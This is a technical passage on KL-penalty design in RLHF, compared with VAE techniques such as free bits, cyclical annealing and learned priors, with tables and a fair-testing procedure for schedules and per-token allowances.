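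Resetting the reference policy resembles cyclical annealing only at the start of each phase, when both remove the penalty's effect and then let it return. Every VAE cycle ends with the same prior and a weight of 1, so it ends up optimizing the same ELBO. In RLHF, each reset gives the next phase a new optimum further from the original reference, and there is no natural point to stop resetting while the proxy reward can still rise.

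A VAE with a learned prior is a closer match to resetting the reference policy, since training moves the prior towards the encoder's output. But all data points share one prior, so even if it matches the encoder's average output perfectly, the information that z carries about each x still adds to the KL penalty. A reference policy depends on the prompt, so resetting it to the current policy brings the penalty to zero on every prompt. The VAE equivalent would be a separate prior for each data point, copied from the encoder, which would remove the limit on information in z.

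Zhou's moving-average reference is a gradual version of the same idea, without the sudden jumps in the penalty.

### Testing a schedule fairly

A schedule changes the average weight, the final weight and the timing all at once. The following procedure separates them:

1. Sweep constant weights first, including zero if the reward is a reliable rule. Allow this sweep as many runs as the search for a good schedule.
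2. Add two constants taken from the schedule itself, its final value and its average over all updates. For Kakkar and colleagues' schedule in a run of 120 steps, these are 0 and 0.002. If the average works as well, the timing did not matter.
3. If β responds to accuracy or reward, record its average at each step and replay those values in a run with a different seed. Similar results would mean that a plan fixed in advance is enough.
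4. Hold the final weight until the reward and KL level off, and extend the constant runs by the same amount. An advantage that disappears was a gain in speed.
5. Compare gold reward at equal numbers of updates and at equal KL from the original reference. Log entropy too, since a schedule that works through exploration should preserve it.
6. Use at least three seeds for each method and fresh prompts for the final evaluation.

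Comparing a step-based schedule with the best constant, and with constants set to the schedule's final value and its average, takes 12 runs (three seeds per setting) in addition to the sweep. If that is too many runs, the constant at the schedule's average is the comparison to keep, because it tests the simplest alternative explanation for the gains in EXPO and *GuirlVG*.

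## Leaving part of the divergence unpenalised

Free bits exempt a set amount of KL from the penalty. In a VAE, this stops the penalty from pushing the information in the latent variable below a minimum. In RLHF, the policy starts at a KL of zero and the reward moves it away from the reference model, so training tends to use up the exempt amount. If β is large enough, the exemption then acts as a soft ceiling on KL.

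### Free bits in a VAE

Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, introduced free bits. The method replaces the KL of each latent dimension, or group of dimensions, with max(λ, KL), which changes the VAE objective to

E[log p(x|z)] − sum over dimensions of max(λ, KL of that dimension)

While a dimension's KL is below λ, its penalty is the constant λ, which has no gradient. With λ = 0.25 nats, the penalty doesn't pull a dimension at 0.1 nats towards the prior, but it applies its full gradient to one at 0.4 nats.

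According to *λ-VAE*, a dimension collapses when the KL gradient on its standard deviation σ exceeds the reconstruction gradient. The KL gradient has size 1/σ − σ, which is 0.21 at σ = 0.9, even though the dimension's KL is only 0.01 nats when its mean is zero. Any λ above 0.01 removes the KL gradient at that point, so even a weak reconstruction gradient can move the dimension further from the prior.

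Free bits do not reward divergence, so the KL can stay below λ if more information would not help the decoder. When Pelsmaeker and Aziz raised the target from 5 to 50 nats, free bits failed to reach the higher targets.

### One threshold or many

A VAE can also have a single threshold for the whole code, max(λ, total KL). *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that a few dimensions then usually account for most of the KL. Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, compared the two versions on the Penn Treebank with a 32-dimensional code:

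| Threshold | λ | KL in nats | Active dimensions | Reconstruction loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain VAE) | – | 0.0 | 0 | 101.3 | 101.4 |
| Whole code | 3 | 2.95 | 3 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| Per dimension | 3 | 2.96 | 32 | 99.9 | 100.5 |
| Whole code | 7 | 7.05 | 4 | 95.6 | 102.8 |
| Per dimension | 7 | 6.74 | 32 | 99.0 | 104.1 |

The total KL ends close to λ in both versions, so the per-dimension runs presumably divided λ among the 32 dimensions. At λ = 7, each dimension would get about 0.22 nats.

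Per-dimension thresholds kept every dimension active, but the encoded information was less useful for reconstruction. About 7 nats of KL lowered the reconstruction loss by 5.6 with a single threshold and by only 2.3 with 32 per-dimension thresholds. The single threshold probably did better because it lets the encoder put all its free KL into the few dimensions that help most. In *ADAVAE*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2022) also chose a single threshold to keep training stable in a VAE built from two GPT-2 models.

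*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* argues that forcing dimensions to be active must improve reconstruction in a standard VAE, because the decoder receives information about the input only through z. Reconstruction did improve in all four runs, but at λ = 7 both kinds of threshold gave worse perplexity than the plain VAE.

Free bits worked best combined with other remedies. Li and colleagues first trained the encoder as an ordinary autoencoder, with no KL term. They then reset the decoder and trained with per-dimension free bits while raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 over ten epochs. At λ = 4, perplexity fell to 96.2 with a KL of 5.0 nats. Pretraining and warm-up without free bits lowered it to 97.7, but with a KL of only 1.0 nat and two active dimensions. So most of the gain in perplexity came from pretraining and warm-up, and free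 bits mainly kept more information in z.

On the Yahoo collection, a single threshold alone gave perplexities of 62.6 to 63.3, worse than the plain VAE's 61.5. The full combination reached 59.2 with a threshold of λ = 6. Its KL was 12.1 nats, about twice the threshold, so λ did not cap the KL in this VAE.

Careful tuning removes most of the difference between free bits and other methods. In the Penn Treebank comparison by Pelsmaeker and Aziz described earlier, free bits reached a perplexity of 101.9 at a rate of 5.0 nats. Five other methods that kept z in use scored between 100.8 and 102.1, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7. Warm-up was slightly worse at 103.7.

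### Smoothing the jump at the threshold

When the KL rises above λ, the penalty gradient jumps from zero to full strength. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) cites Chen and colleagues, who attribute optimisation difficulties to this jump. Soft free bits, described earlier, avoids the jump by changing β in small steps.

In *Learning deep autoregressive models for hierarchical data*, Andersson, Wahlström and Schön (2021) smooth the threshold. They multiply each dimension's KL by min(KL/λ, 1) and treat that factor as a constant when computing gradients. At half the threshold, the penalty gradient has half its usual strength. This is equivalent to a penalty of KL²/(2λ) below the threshold and KL − λ/2 above it. The change removes the jump in the gradient at the threshold, but it also penalises KL below the threshold.

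Andersson and colleagues used this version on recorded speech and handwriting. They also halved λ every 300,000 iterations, so the objective gradually approached the ordinary ELBO, as it does in a warm-up.

### The same exemption in RLHF

Since max(λ, KL) equals λ + max(0, KL − λ), and adding a constant does not affect training, the RLHF counterpart of free bits maximises

E[r] − β·max(0, KL − λ)

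This is a hinge penalty, and λ is now an allowance. Below λ, extra KL costs nothing, so the objective favours any change that raises the reward. Above λ, each extra nat costs β, as usual. Along the reward–KL frontier, where each extra nat brings less reward than the one before, the optimum is therefore at

KL = max(λ, the KL that the same β would give without an allowance)

For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and an allowance of 6 nats, the optimal KLs are:

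| β | Ordinary penalty | Hinge penalty | Smoothed hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.289 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.224 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Adding an allowance without changing β never lowers the final KL. At β = 0.1 it doesn't change the optimum, and at β = 1 it raises the KL from 0.5 to 6 nats. The allowance caps the KL only if β exceeds the frontier's slope at λ (0.289 here). Anyone who adds an allowance to limit the KL will usually need to raise β as well.

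In the small Gaussian model used earlier to illustrate controllers, a hinge with β = 0.5 and λ = 6 reaches 6 nats at update 116 and then stays within about 0.1 nats of it. It gets there faster than a constant weight of 0.29 and avoids the large overshoot of Ziegler and colleagues' controller. But with a very large β, the jump at the threshold becomes a problem again. At β = 5, one update above the threshold pushes the KL back down to about 4.5 nats.

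The hinge also gives up some protection, because policies that earn the same reward within the allowance score equally. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, removing its wrong answers takes only 2.3 nats. With an allowance of 6 nats, a policy could also discard all but 2.5% of the reference's probability on correct answers without penalty, whereas an ordinary penalty would favour the more varied policy. The hinge doesn't discourage a policy from exploiting a flaw in the reward model either, if doing so takes less than 6 nats.

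*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies a hinge penalty to harmfulness instead of KL. The penalty is a fixed weight times the amount by which the average harmfulness score exceeds a limit. The paper proves that, for rewards between 0 and R_max, the excess at the optimum is at most R_max divided by the weight. With a maximum reward of 10 and a weight of 20, the excess is at most 0.5.

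For KL, a stronger result holds, because the excess is zero once β is above the frontier's slope at λ. Pandit and colleagues kept an ordinary KL penalty alongside their hinge, so their results are not evidence about a KL allowance.

### Per-token and whole-response allowances

Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats over a 24-token response averages 0.25 nats per token. If the allowance is 6 nats for the whole response, all 6 can occur at a single token, whereas a per-token allowance covers only 0.25 nats at each one. The table shows how far each rule lets the policy raise one token's probability if the other tokens at that position keep their relative proportions.

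| Reference probability | Highest probability within 0.25 nats | KL of making the token certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 0.69 nats |
| 10% | 36% | 2.3 nats |
| 0.25% | 9% | 6.0 nats |

Under the whole-response allowance, all three tokens could become certain without penalty, provided the rest of the response stayed close enough to the reference. Under the per-token allowance, making the rarest one certain would leave 5.75 nats to penalise. When the two allowances have the same total, the per-token rule is never more lenient, because one token's unused allowance cannot offset another's excess.

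A whole-response hinge on the KL averaged over prompts gives the same frontier as a constant weight. In the Gaussian example, the optimal policy at an allowance of 6 nats is also optimal under a constant penalty with β = 0.289. Once both runs converge, the hinge therefore cannot outperform a well-chosen constant, although it may converge sooner. Applying the allowance to each prompt separately changes the result, because every prompt then has the same limit, regardless of how much reward extra nats would bring there.

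A per-token hinge also changes which policy is optimal. For a given whole-response KL, that policy's reward cannot exceed the frontier's, so the hinge can help only if whole-response KL is a poor measure of harmful drift. This could be the case, for example, if many small changes in wording matter less than one large change, or the reverse.

### Why tokens differ from latent dimensions

In a standard VAE, every latent dimension has the same prior and the decoder receives them all at once. Two dimensions could swap places, along with their network weights, without changing the model. Tokens come in order, and changing one alters the context for every later one. Their roles also differ greatly. A single token can determine whether a model checks its answer, while hundreds of others carry out the calculation.

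In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a response into attempts at an answer and decisions about whether to stop or try again. An attempt of L tokens contributes L terms to the KL, while a decision contributes one. If each token diverges by 0.02 nats, a 300-token attempt adds 6 nats to the KL and a decision adds 0.02. They conclude that the penalty strongly restricts how the model produces answers but hardly restricts how it judges them.

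This conclusion depends on the divergence per token being similar in both parts. Raising the probability of trying again from 5% to 50% adds 0.83 nats of divergence, as much as about 40 tokens of the attempt, so a decision adds little divergence only if its probability needs a small change.

The experiments do not test the claim about the penalty, since they compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked examples and do not vary the KL weight. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter model to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, reinforcement learning reached 34% accuracy and fine-tuning on examples with self-correction reached 0%. The model trained with reinforcement learning still rejected roughly half of its wrong answers on unfamiliar problems, while the fine-tuned model came to reject almost none on the harder ones.

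A uniform per-token allowance would favour long passages. With 0.02 nats free per token, the 300-token attempt could change by 6 nats without penalty, but the decision could change by only 0.02 nats. Nearly all of the 0.83 nats needed for the larger change in the decision would be penalised. In a VAE, dividing an allowance equally at least gives interchangeable dimensions equal room, but tokens are not interchangeable.

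### Clipping estimates instead of the KL

Training code usually has a noisy estimate of the KL from each sampled response, and applying max(0, estimate − λ) to each one does not give the hinge penalty. Some estimates are above the true KL and others are below it, and k1 can be negative. Clipping keeps the high estimates and discards the low ones, so the average penalty is too large.

For example, suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The k1 estimates are 0.69 and −0.41, which average to the true KL of 0.14 nats. This is below an allowance of 0.25 nats, so the correct penalty is zero. Subtracting the allowance from each sample and clipping at zero before averaging gives 0.44 half the time and zero otherwise, an average penalty of 0.22.

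The same thing happens with whole responses. If the log-probability ratios are Gaussian and the true KL is 4 nats, counting only the part of each response's ratio above a 6-nat allowance gives an average excess of 0.40 nats instead of zero. At a true KL of 6 nats, the average excess is 1.4 nats. The penalty therefore starts to act well before the policy has used its allowance. The k3 estimator is never negative, but single samples can still exceed the allowance when the true KL is below it.

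When the allowance λ covers a whole response, the remedy is to average the divergence over the batch before comparing it with λ. If the average is above λ, the code applies the ordinary penalty to the whole batch. Otherwise it applies none. With 1,024 responses, as in the earlier examples, the average has little noise.

For a per-token allowance, the code can compute the exact KL at each position by summing over the vocabulary. This requires both models' full next-token distributions, so it uses more memory than keeping only the sampled tokens' probabilities.

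### Relaxing the penalty on uncertain tokens

Two studies from 2025 lower the penalty on tokens where a model is uncertain, but neither sets an allowance for unpenalised divergence. The selected tokens can diverge by any amount with little or no penalty, while the others incur a penalty from the first fraction of a nat.

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers by writing out each step. After pretraining on numbers of up to seven digits, the model correctly added 49% of pairs of eight-digit numbers. It usually failed at a few critical tokens, where it had to copy an extra digit but treated the number as shorter.

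One method multiplies each token's KL term by the reference model's certainty raised to a power, which was 150 in the main experiment. Certainty is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. At a certainty of 0.999, the penalty keeps 86% of its strength. Critical tokens had a certainty about 0.13 lower than the rest, and at 0.87 the penalty is about a billionth of its full strength.

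The model learned eight-digit addition better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its initial level. Over nine seeds, raising the certainty to powers from 10 to 500 gave slight improvements with wide error margins, but performance dropped sharply at a power of 10,000. At that power, even a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its penalty, so the penalty on ordinary tokens was probably useful.

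However, the baseline may have been weak. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 5, while the reward was at most 1. If the code scaled the reward and the KL penalty the same way, the optimal policy under the standard penalty would raise the odds of a correct answer by only 22%. Vassoyan and colleagues did not sweep the coefficient, so a smaller constant value might have helped just as much.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, tested a similar idea on larger models with a method called Archer. Archer sets the KL weight to zero on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response, and to 0.001 on the rest. It also lets the probabilities of high-entropy tokens change by up to 50% before clipping, instead of 20%. Their reasoning is that high-entropy tokens often set the direction of an argument, while low-entropy ones mostly supply facts or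 complete words.

On six mathematics benchmarks, Archer scored 4.6 to 5.8 points higher on average than GRPO, for models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty at all, so this comparison cannot show whether exempting some tokens is better than penalising every token. Runs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, separate some of the changes:

| Method | Clip range, high-entropy tokens | KL weight, other tokens | Score |
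|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | 0 | 26.0 |
| Archer | 0.5 | 0 | 26.6 |
| Archer | 0.5 | 0.001 | 29.4 |
| Archer | 0.5 | 0.005 | 26.2 |
| Archer | 0.2 | 0.001 | 27.7 |
| Archer | 0.6 | 0.001 | 26.0 |

Without any KL penalty, Archer was only 0.6 points ahead of GRPO. Adding a KL penalty with weight 0.001 on low-entropy tokens raised its score by another 2.8 points, so some penalty seems to have helped, even with a verifiable reward. But widening the clip range from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the score by 3.4 points, more than removing the penalty did. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or single runs vary a lot.

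Liu and colleagues say that a uniform penalty slows learning and lowers final performance. These runs do not include the key comparison, a weight of 0.001 on every token. Exempting a fifth of the tokens also lowers the average weight by a fifth, which could explain part of any gain.

The two methods also measure uncertainty differently. Vassoyan and colleagues measure it with the frozen reference model, so a critical token stays exempt throughout training, whereas Liu and colleagues use the entropy of the responses being trained on. Under Liu and colleagues' method, a token that was originally uncertain can become penalised once the policy grows confident about it, and the penalty then pulls the policy back towards the reference at that token.

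None of these studies compares a true per-token allowance with a tuned constant weight. A fair test would first sweep constant weights on all tokens, then give an exact per-token hinge and an exemption for high-entropy tokens the same number of tuning runs each. It should also include a run that exempts a random fifth of the tokens. If that run does as well as the entropy-based exemption, the gain came from a weaker penalty overall, and a lower constant weight would be simpler.
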